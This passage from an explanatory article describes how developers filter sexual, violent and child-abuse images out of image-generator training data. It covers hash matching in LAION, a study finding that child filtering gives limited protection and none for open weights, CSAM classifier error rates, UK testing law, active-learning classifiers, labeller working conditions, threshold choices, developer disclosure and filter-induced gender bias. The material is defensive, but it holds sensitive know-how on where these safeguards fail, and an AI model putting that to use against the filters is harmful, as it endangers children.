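The conclusion about "many thousands" does not follow either, because the lists contain only known material. LAION's own figures suggest that such lists can miss a lot. IWF and C3P together accounted for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, nearly half the total, were found only through Thiel's short list. He had also searched this particular dataset with perceptual hashes and classifiers, which can find altered copies and new images, while LAION matched only exact hashes. Thiel's 3,226 suspected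 items also exceed LAION's supposed maximum, though outside organisations had not validated most of them. The true number is unknown, but LAION is still right to advise anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

### Old copies and finished models

LAION hosted only links to the images and could not delete the copies others had downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory says that open datasets are hard to clean, or to stop from spreading, when no central authority holds the data.

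LAION's remedy depends on the holders of old copies choosing to clean them. They compare their list of links with the new one and delete every entry that is missing from it. The two lists differ by tens of millions of entries, almost all of them harmless or merely explicit, so the difference does not serve as a directory of illegal images. Anyone who downloads the images again can also choose to check each file against LAION's stored hash and reject it if the image behind the link has changed.

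Neither measure affects a model that has already been trained, because its weights contain no image files to compare with a list. The developer would have to retrain it on clean data or withdraw it, but people who had already downloaded open weights would keep their copies.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Even with a perfect hash list, a model might still be able to generate CSAM by combining concepts it learned from legal pictures. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain this problem in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. United States law defines CSAM by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a model that has learned each from separate pictures may be able to combine them. To prevent this by filtering the training data, a developer has to remove at least one of the two elements, which also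 removes the CSAM itself.

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with technology and society, recommended this separation to developers as part of their Safety by Design programme. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* applies the programme from a model's development through its deployment and maintenance. In April 2024 ten companies committed to the programme's principles. OpenAI's *Adopting safety by design principles* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

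A developer can separate images of children from adult sexual content by removing either one from the training data. Removing adult sexual content takes away little that most users of a general-purpose generator want, but it is hard to say exactly where such content begins. Runway, which makes video and image generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving either minors or adults out of its training data. Images of children are easier to define, since the law sets an age, but children appear in family photographs, schoolbooks and medical guides. A third option is to remove people altogether, though few customers would want the resulting generator. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose makers removed people from its data and then could not get it to draw them.

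The commitments are hard to check from outside. Creţu and colleagues found no agreed definition of data filtering in policy documents or research papers. Creţu also observes that many companies publicly support the recommendations without disclosing which measures they have put in place or how well those work (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article from the German research centre CISPA).

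### Testing whether removing children works

Creţu and colleagues ran the first evaluation of child filtering and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They defined a child as any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings and pictures that show only part of the body, since a model can learn from those too. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors on two sets of captioned images. Some detectors searched the captions for keywords, some estimated age from faces, and others used language models or models that answer questions about a picture. Using captions helped to find some children that were missed using pictures, and vice versa.

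The best detector found 94% of the children, so it would still miss millions of pictures of children in a pool of billions of images. The most accurate detectors also needed a lot of computing power, which matters when a developer has to run them on that many images.

For the second part, the researchers trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed this combination. The team measured protection by how much effort a user needs to get such a picture. Someone who fails can try again, so a low share of bad outputs is weak evidence of safety against a determined user.

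By that measure, filtering made the target picture harder to produce, but a determined user could still produce it. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and none to models with open weights. A better detector would not change the conclusion for open weights, because they found that a user could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering.

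The filter also changed harmless pictures, because removing images of children removes much of what appears beside them, such as parents, toys and playgrounds. Koltermann reports that models trained on unfiltered data often drew mothers with babies. With filtered data, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the mothers looked noticeably older. Playgrounds became harder to generate too. A developer who adopts this filter has to check how the model draws everyday subjects such as family life, as well as whether the filter prevents the intended harm.

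The study is a limited guide to current products. A child wearing glasses is an ordinary sight, and a model may combine those two concepts more or less easily than it would combine children and sexual content. The researchers tested an older design of generator and kept a ready-made text encoder. They also did not measure the effect of the checks on prompts and outputs that a company can add to a closed model. Most importantly, they removed images of children rather than sexual content, so their results are little guide to what happens when a developer removes sexual content and keeps images of children.

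### What a classifier adds to hash lists

Hash lists cannot recognise new images, so companies also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the need for these classifiers has grown because offenders keep producing new material, some of it with image generators.

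Few organisations are allowed to hold real abuse images for training, so some developers use a proxy system, which is trained without them and looks for indirect signs of abuse. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that proxy systems miss abuse that does not fit those signs, and that a safety engineer choosing a tool usually cannot find out whether it is a proxy or was trained on real images.

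On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM classifier with a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. Organisations approved by OpenAI can use it free of charge, but they must have a way to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC.

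Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from OpenAI and two early testers. On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. At fal, a company that runs image and video generators for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. The 72% measures precision and the 90% measures recall, on different companies' material, so the two figures do not describe a single test.

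Recall also varied by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, but between 84.5% and 90.3% of those showing children from the other racial groups in the model card. If real images follow the same pattern, a filter built on this signal would leave abuse images of Black children in the data two to four times as often as those of children from the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues call for OpenAI to investigate the cause, but credit it for publishing the gap, since other vendors publish nothing and may do no better. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

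Another limit in the model card, especially important to curators, is that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set of 1,000 illegal and 1,000 harmless images, it would make 900 correct flags and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. In a pool the size of LAION-5B with 2,236 illegal images, it would make about 2,000 correct flags and 5.85 million false ones, so only about one flag in 2,900 would be right. The 72% from fal is based on the classifier's most confident flags in one business's traffic, and the figure for a web pool would probably be much lower.

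A developer can discard 5.85 million images out of 5.85 billion with little loss. Having trained people review them all before reporting the illegal ones is much harder, and the work is distressing. A curator therefore has good reason to run hash matching first, discard what the classifier flags at a low threshold, and send only the highest-scoring images to reviewers.

### Testing a finished model within the law

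A developer also needs to know what the trained model can produce, but asking it for an illegal image may be a crime if the model generates one. Runway says it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible", and developers have several ways to test within that limit.

One way to test the model is to use a harmless stand-in, like the one Creţu and colleagues used. This measures whether the model can combine two things that the filter was supposed to keep apart, but the tester has to justify treating the stand-in as equivalent to the real target. Creţu says that researchers need better stand-ins. Another way is to test the ingredients separately, by checking whether the model draws adult nudity, where that is lawful, and whether it draws children in everyday scenes. A model that does both well may be able to combine them, and the developer should assume that it can. The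 developer can also test the check on prompts with the generator disconnected, so that no picture results. This helps evaluate the finished service but not the model itself, which is all that people receive when the weights are open.

Britain has created a legal route to direct testing. In November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a speaker in the House of Lords explained that developers and safety organisations could otherwise face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test. Hanson (2025), the responsible minister, extended the proposal in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April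 2026.

The defence gives a minister the power to authorise tests through regulations, and testers cannot rely on it until regulations cover their organisation and purpose. Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations first, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing.

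The testing would also be voluntary. The government's factsheet describes only a power to permit testing, whereas an explanatory note in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* describes an amendment that would make providers of general-purpose generators assess this risk. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

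The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act provides defences for the communications regulator Ofcom, the intelligence services and anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, notes that only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June. In August the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force. A developer planning such tests in Britain has to check the regulations and the start dates first, and a British authorisation would not protect colleagues who run the same test in another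 country.

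## Building a classifier that removes sexual and violent images

Unlike CSAM, most sexual and violent pictures are legal to collect and label, so a developer can train a classifier on them directly. OpenAI published an account of how it did this for DALL·E 2, using a procedure it had already tried on GLIDE, an earlier generator. It filtered out graphic violence and sexual content, and its filters judged the picture without the caption. The procedure has four steps:

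1. Write a specification that defines each category.
2. Collect a few hundred examples for each category, including images that belong to it (positive) and images that do not (negative).
3. Improve the classifier by active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose the images that people label next.
4. Run the finished classifier on the whole dataset, with a threshold that favours recall over precision.

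### What the specification has to settle

OpenAI's account does not include the specification, which contains the hard decisions about what to remove. Paintings, medical pictures, news photographs and pictures of breastfeeding can all look like the images a developer wants to remove.

One approach is to define the category by what is visible. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how to steer generators away from inappropriate images, did this for nudity by counting only exposed genitalia as inappropriate and allowing other provocative pictures. A filter using that rule would keep lingerie advertisements and photographs of breastfeeding but remove images of Michelangelo's David and many anatomical drawings. Labellers can apply such a rule quickly and will mostly agree.

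A rule based on purpose, such as "made to arouse", would keep the statue and the anatomical drawing. But labellers would disagree more often, and the classifier would have to infer the purpose from the picture without the museum page or textbook it came from. A developer can write exceptions for art and medicine into the specification and add such pictures as negative examples, but the classifier may then also pass pornographic drawings that resemble art.

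News photographs complicate the filtering of violent images. A picture of people killed in a war may show the same injuries as a still from a horror film, and a generator can learn what wounds look like from either. A rule against visible wounds would keep more pictures of soldiers, refugees and ruined streets than a rule against all war pictures.

Developers can also train a classifier on people's ratings instead of writing a rule. *Safe Latent Diffusion* used a second classifier, Q16, trained on pictures that people had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Q16 learned to treat pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. This approach can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but the results depend on who the raters were and which pictures they saw. The rated pictures included hardly any explicit nudity, so Q16 did poorly on pornography and the researchers had to add a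 separate nudity detector.

Grading images by severity lets a developer later move the boundary for what to remove without having everything labelled again. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, that OpenAI had internal grades of this kind. "V3" meant graphic detail of death, violence or serious injury, and V2 and V1 were lower grades.

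No specification covers every case. Perrigo describes a worker labelling text for OpenAI who came to a story in which a character's consent was unclear. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the document records no answer. Someone has to answer such questions and add the answers to the specification, or labellers will settle them differently.

### Active learning and the two kinds of error

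A few hundred examples are far too few to train a reliable classifier, and labelling random images is a slow way to get more. If 1% of the images in a pool are sexual, a labeller has to look at about a hundred to find one. OpenAI therefore chose images to label in two ways, each meant to reduce a different type of error.

To reduce the number of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged, OpenAI had people label flagged images and used their corrections to train it. OpenAI first lowered the classifier's threshold until it caught nearly every harmful image it could, which also made it flag a great many harmless ones. Most of the images the labellers saw were therefore harmless, which spared them some of the worst material. Their corrections trained the classifier not to mistake, for instance, a beach photograph for pornography. The method could not reveal harmful images that the classifier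 scored as safe, because the labellers never saw them.

To reduce false negatives, the harmful images that the classifier misses, OpenAI used nearest-neighbour search:

1. It split the labelled images into a training part and a test part, trained a classifier on the first and tried it on the second. It repeated this with different splits, training hundreds of versions, so that classifiers that had not seen an image in training could judge it.
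2. It picked out the positive examples that these classifiers tended to score as harmless.
3. It searched the unlabelled dataset for the images that looked most like them.
4. People labelled what the search found, and the new labels went into the next version of the classifier.

If the labelled set contains three explicit pencil drawings and the classifier misses all of them, the search may find hundreds more. That is enough for the classifier to learn that pencil drawings can be explicit. With enough computing power, OpenAI could finish this step in minutes instead of hours or days.

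Nearest-neighbour search needs a labelled positive example to start from. If a type of sexual image resembles nothing in the labelled set, neither method is likely to find it. The variety of the first few hundred examples therefore matters more than their number, and a developer should include drawings, old photographs and adults of different ages, skin colours and body types.

### The people who label the images

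Nearest-neighbour search also affects labellers, who often work for outside contractors. It finds images that resemble known harmful ones, so many of the images they have to look at will be harmful too.

Perrigo investigated one such contractor, Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Most of the work he describes was on text. From November 2021, around three dozen workers in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labelled passages for a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data.

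Perrigo reported that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama put the workers' pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and said the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Three workers put the workload at 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put it at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions.

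In a separate pilot in February 2022, Sama collected images for OpenAI instead of labelling ones that OpenAI already had. It delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and did not need them for its training-data filters. It also said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they showed. According to Sama, OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work had begun, and Sama then ended the pilot.

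OpenAI told Perrigo only that the images were meant to make its systems safer, so it is unclear from his report whether they were used for the DALL·E 2 filter. The report does show why a developer should give suppliers a written list of forbidden categories before collection starts. Sama also cancelled the text contracts eight months early. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One of them told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

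### Why most of what a filter removes is harmless

Sexual images are far more common than CSAM, but still rare enough that even a good filter removes mostly harmless images. For example, if 1% of 100 million images were sexual, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless images would remove 990,000 sexual images and 3.96 million harmless ones.

| | Sexual | Harmless | All |
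|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Removed | 990,000 | 3,960,000 | 4,950,000 |
| Left in | 10,000 | 95,040,000 | 95,050,000 |

The filter removes 4.95 million images, only one in five of which is sexual, and leaves 10,000 sexual images in the pool. This looks much like the result for DALL·E 2, where most of the 5% of images that the filters removed did not break any rules. OpenAI did not publish its filters' recall or the share of harmful images in its data, so outsiders cannot tell how similar the two results are.

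The two kinds of active learning change different columns of this table. If labelling flagged images cut false alarms from 4% of harmless images to 1%, the filter would remove 1.98 million images, half of them sexual. The developer would keep almost 3 million more harmless images, but the filter would still miss 10,000 sexual ones. Nearest-neighbour search is meant to raise recall, which would have to reach 99.9% to reduce the missed images to 1,000.

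A classifier can have high overall accuracy even if most of the images it removes are harmless. Gadre and colleagues report that LAION's NSFW classifier was right on 96.1% of images in a held-out test and their own retrained version on 97.4%. Both were trained on the same 682,000 images, roughly half of them NSFW. If each classifier were equally accurate on safe and NSFW images, about 20% of the images LAION's version removed from the invented pool would be sexual, compared with about 27% for the retrained version. The gain of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy would keep about 1.3 million more harmless images in the pool.

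### Checking what the filter missed

A developer can estimate precision by looking at a sample of the removed images. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed images are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

*DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion, shows how recall measured on a test sample can overstate a detector's performance. Its makers labelled 5,000 images by hand to test an NSFW detector. Precision was 31.5%, so more than two-thirds of the flagged images were harmless. Recall was 97.2% on the labelled images, but only 30.4% after an adjustment. A gap like this appears when flagged images make up a much larger share of the test sample than of the full collection. The sample then contains few unflagged images, and each miss among them stands for many more in the collection.

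A check on the remaining images avoids this problem, but it has to be large. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual collection of web documents with images, reports that a check of 1,000 images left after filtering found nothing explicit. That result is evidence only against gross failures. In the invented pool, a filter with only 90% recall would leave 100,000 sexual images, about one in 950, and a random check of 1,000 would miss them all about a third of the time. A check of 10,000 would find about ten, compared with about one for the filter with 99% recall.

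Developers often combine detectors, and how they do it affects both false positives and false negatives. *mOSCAR* tagged an image as NSFW only if one detector scored it above 0.8 for pornography, drawn or photographed, and a second found exposed nudity with a score above 0.5. Requiring two detectors to agree spares more harmless images but misses more explicit ones. Aubin and colleagues ran three detectors over MONET and discarded every image that at least one of them flagged, which has the opposite effect.

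### One classifier, four thresholds

LAION's classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe. LAION and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, have used it in very different ways.

| Use | Images removed | Share of LAION-5B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Above 0.95, if the text also contains suspicious keywords | 1.121% (65 million) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Above 0.45 | 3.044% (176 million) |
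| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Above 0.1 | Not stated |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, final training | Above 0.98 | Not stated |

The two LAION versions differ by 111 million pairs. The lower threshold accounts for only part of this difference, because the research version also requires a keyword to remove a pair. A threshold of 0.95 without keywords would have removed between 1.121% and 3.044% of pairs.

LAION chose a threshold of 0.45 after looking at images and judging that most of the NSFW content scored higher. Aubin and colleagues also tuned one of their thresholds by hand. When they arranged example images by score, the images changed gradually from safe to explicit, with no obvious cutoff. Gadre and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 for their caption filter after spot checks on a random million captions. A threshold is only meaningful for a particular classifier, since 0.1 on one scale may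 be stricter than 0.5 on another.

LAION had a more specific reason for choosing 0.95. It reports that the overwhelming majority of the CSAM it had matched scored above 0.99 and that the lowest score was 0.95. But in the work log in the same post, LAION mentions 92 samples from Thiel's investigation that scored below 0.95, for which Thiel supplied hashes. These statements conflict unless they refer to different sets of matches, and LAION does not explain the difference. The 0.95 threshold would have missed those 92 samples, so LAION needed hash matching to catch them.

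### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the complaints about it

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the threshold of 0.1 as "conservative". The company trained version 2.0 from scratch on the LAION-5B images that passed this filter and had a high enough aesthetic score. The filter was meant to remove pornography, and the card mentions no equivalent for violence, although it acknowledges that LAION-5B contains violent images.

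Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the company removed sexual content to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him telling users that an open model cannot have both children and NSFW content, so one of them must be removed. Thorn and All Tech Is Human later recommended that developers keep the two separate.

When the model came out in November 2022, some users objected that removing nudity was censorship and restricted artistic freedom. Artnet News quotes one who asked what had happened to the model "being a snapshot of the internet". Others found that it no longer imitated particular artists or drew celebrities well, and suspected that Stability AI had deleted the relevant pictures from the training data. Mostaque denied this. He explained that version 2.0 used a new text encoder, trained on LAION's data instead of OpenAI's,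 and that LAION's data contained far fewer artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) likewise reported that only the NSFW change came from cleaning the training data. Because Stability AI changed the filter and the encoder in the same release, users could not easily tell which change had caused which effect.

The filter did cause one complaint. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. A very low threshold would be expected to have this effect, because a portrait or a picture of a swimmer has more in common with a nude than a picture of a mountain does. The pictures it wrongly removes are therefore mostly of people, and more often of women than of men, which is a problem in its own right.

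Within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, which it made by training the existing models further with the threshold at 0.98. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, lists 220,000 further training steps for the smaller version, after 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered data. The larger version was trained for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one. Restoring missing material this way took much less training than starting again, as OpenAI had argued when it chose strict filters for DALL·E 2.

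Stability AI said that the new filter still removed adult content, just with fewer false positives. That is hard to accept in full, because LAION had to lower its threshold to 0.45 to remove most of the NSFW images. A threshold of 0.98 probably let many back in, alongside the pictures of children still in the data. A threshold between 0.1 and 0.98 might have restored most of the pictures of people while better keeping sexual images apart from pictures of children, as Mostaque wanted, but Stability AI published no counts that would show whether it tried one.

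### What developers disclose about their filters now

To judge a data filter, an outsider needs to know the definition of the category, the classifier, the threshold, the share of images removed, and the recall and how it was measured. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 gives the procedure and the share removed but not the threshold or the recall. Most developers of current generators disclose less.

*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an open-weight generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes seven stages of data filtering and lists the shares of nature, design and people in the data. It describes the NSFW filter in one sentence, as excluding "sexual, violent, or other offensive" material, and gives no classifier, threshold or share of images removed. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes its filter more vaguely, as removing "inappropriate content". The 2.0 model also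 edits pictures that users supply, but the report describes no safety filter for the editing examples when they enter training. A last stage reuses earlier filters with stricter thresholds, but the report does not name them.

*HiDream-I1* (2025), on another Chinese open-weight model, names LAION's classifier but doesn't give the threshold. Readers can therefore infer very little about how strict the filtering was, since Stability AI used the same classifier at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.98. The paper on the model's successor, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), cites a pretrained NSFW classifier and also gives no figures.

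Black Forest Labs, the German-American company that makes the FLUX generators, has written more about safety than most makers of open-weight models. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company explains that it filters several categories of nude and pornographic images out of its training data, and removes known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation. The article gives figures only for later steps, such as fine-tuning that reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98%. It mentions violence only among the filters on the company's hosted services. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, which covers one of the smaller FLUX.2 models, lists the quantity of training data and the collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed".

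The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The template has a field for measures, such as keyword lists and classifiers, that remove illegal content. Providers need to give only a general description and don't have to disclose trade secrets. The field doesn't cover legal pornography or legal violent images, so a provider could complete the template without mentioning the filters that this section describes.

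Black Forest Labs gives little detail in that field of its summary for FLUX 3, the newest FLUX model. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company follows the law and best practices to remove illegal or harmful content through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering", and refers readers to a policy page, but gives no categories, thresholds or counts.

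The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) gives the section on data processing 16.67 out of 100 for completeness, though that section also covers copyright. The summary as a whole gets a B for transparency and a C for usefulness, which is better than most. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 got a C+ and a D+, and Midjourney got a D and a D+.

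Google is harder to assess. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models for which the group could find no summary, including two of Google's image generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast, and four FLUX.2 models. The group calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist, since it found Google's other summaries only by accident. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also criticises Microsoft's wording, because saying that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content leaves readers unsure whether it used them at all.

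A few developers avoid much of the problem by not using web images. Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content* covers a model from Bria, which trains only on licensed pictures and requires its suppliers to guarantee that they contain no harmful material. Professional image banks have good commercial reasons to keep pornography out of their catalogues, but a contractual guarantee doesn't measure how much harmful material the pictures contain, and it leaves the checking to the suppliers.

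The MONET dataset comes with the fullest recent disclosure of how images were filtered. Aubin and colleagues name their three detectors and publish charts of the score distributions with the thresholds marked. They also release one detector's score for every image, so anyone who thinks the filter is too loose can apply a stricter threshold. A company that keeps its training data private cannot let others refilter it this way, but it could publish the charts, the thresholds and the share removed without revealing any images.

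## When the filter itself adds bias, and how to correct it

A filter for explicit images can also change how a model draws people in images that aren't explicit. OpenAI found this when it tested the sex and violence filters for DALL·E 2. It trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model drew less explicit and violent material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

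### What caption counts show and hide

The filters analyzed only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI used the captions to estimate what the filters had removed. It counted a handful of words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", in all the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes even with hundreds of millions of captions. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

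If 100 captions contained each word, 86 with "woman" and 94 with "man" would remain. A dataset that started with equal numbers would end up with 47.8% women (86 ÷ 180). That shift seems too small to make female chief executives disappear.

But an overall count can hide a much larger change in a single occupation. In the invented pool of 1,000 pictures captioned "CEO", 850 show men and 150 show women. If the filters removed them at the average rates, 799 men and 129 women would remain, and the share of women would fall from 15% to 13.9%. If the filters instead removed 90 of the 150 pictures of women, perhaps because many were provocative stock photographs, the share would fall to 7%. Losing those 90 pictures would not noticeably change the count of "woman" in the whole dataset.

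OpenAI did not publish counts for captions containing "CEO", so it is unclear how much of the change came from the data. The model may also have amplified the bias it learned. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias research, distinguishes such amplification from "censorship bias", which arises when safety filters suppress content about certain identities. Both may have affected the pictures of chief executives.

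### Do the data or the classifiers cause the skew?

OpenAI offered two explanations. The dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a filter that made no mistakes would remove more images of women. Or the classifiers may be biased, because of how OpenAI built them or how it defined the categories. A better classifier would help only with the second problem.

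*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers for bias, using only images the researchers assumed were safe, so that every flag counted as a mistake. The test used about 11,000 captioned web images of people from a Google dataset and a similar number of photographs from MSCOCO, a standard research collection. People had already labelled perceived gender and skin tone in both sets. The table shows the share of the Google images that each classifier wrongly flagged.

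| Classifier | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-CNN, an older image classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

LAION's classifier wrongly flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. If a pool contained equal numbers of each, removing the flagged pictures would leave a pool in which 45.1% showed women, a larger shift than OpenAI's caption counts imply. The gap was smaller on MSCOCO, where the classifier wrongly flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men, and the safety checker wrongly flagged both at almost the same rate. On 11,685 pictures without people, LAION's classifier made one mistake.

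Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. To find out what had triggered the flags, Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of each picture most affected the score. For LAION's classifier, they did this by covering random parts of the picture and measuring how the score changed. Women's faces strongly affected the scores from all three classifiers. In one picture, the score depended mainly on a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. Some of the flagged men had features that people associate with women. A woman's face is not explicit content, so its effect on the scores is good evidence that the classifiers themselves are biased.

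The results for age vary more. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64 and 1.2% of those under 15. The safety checker flagged children most often, at 9.1%, and many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. The set had only 223 pictures of people over 64, too few to conclude much about older people from either result.

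The skin-tone results are also uncertain. Lighter-skinned people appeared in about eight times as many pictures as darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues also examined one attribute at a time, so if the lighter-skinned group contained more women, part of the difference in results could be due to gender.

In the audit, Leu and colleagues measured only false alarms, not how many explicit images each classifier missed, partly because collecting such images raises ethical problems. The table therefore cannot show which classifier is best, since one that flagged nothing would have a perfect score. Leu and colleagues also argue that these classifiers are likely to censor art that shows the female body, but they did not test any collection of art.

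They ran LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.7. Stability AI used 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and lowering the threshold never flags fewer pictures. This supports the company's later admission that its filter had removed a great many people from the data.

### Deriving the correction

OpenAI corrected the skew by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made less common. The method, adapted from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups need more weight.

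The developer draws equal numbers of images at random from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, then trains a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. Suppose that a certain kind of picture makes up a share *u* of the unfiltered dataset and a share *f* of the filtered one. Among the sampled pictures of that kind, the proportion from each dataset will be

P(unfiltered | image) = *u* ÷ (*u* + *f*)

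P(filtered | image) = *f* ÷ (*u* + *f*)

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the sum and gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image) = *u* ÷ *f*

Pictures of this kind make up a share *f* of the filtered dataset. If each one counts *u* ÷ *f* times, together they count as *f* × (*u* ÷ *f*) = *u*, their original share. In training, the developer multiplies the loss (the model's error) on each picture by that picture's weight. In OpenAI's example, the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, so its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

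OpenAI also illustrated the idea with cats and dogs. Half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. With 100 of each at the start, the calculation is:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 (1/2) | 100 (1/2) |
| After filtering | 50 (2/3) | 25 (1/3) |
| P(unfiltered \| image) | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| P(filtered \| image) | 4/7 | 2/5 |
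| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Pictures × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The weighted totals are equal again. OpenAI counted each dog twice and each cat once, which gives the same 2 to 1 ratio as the formula. Unlike OpenAI's, the formula's weights add up to the number of pictures, so the overall strength of training stays the same.

### Why the classifier must be weak

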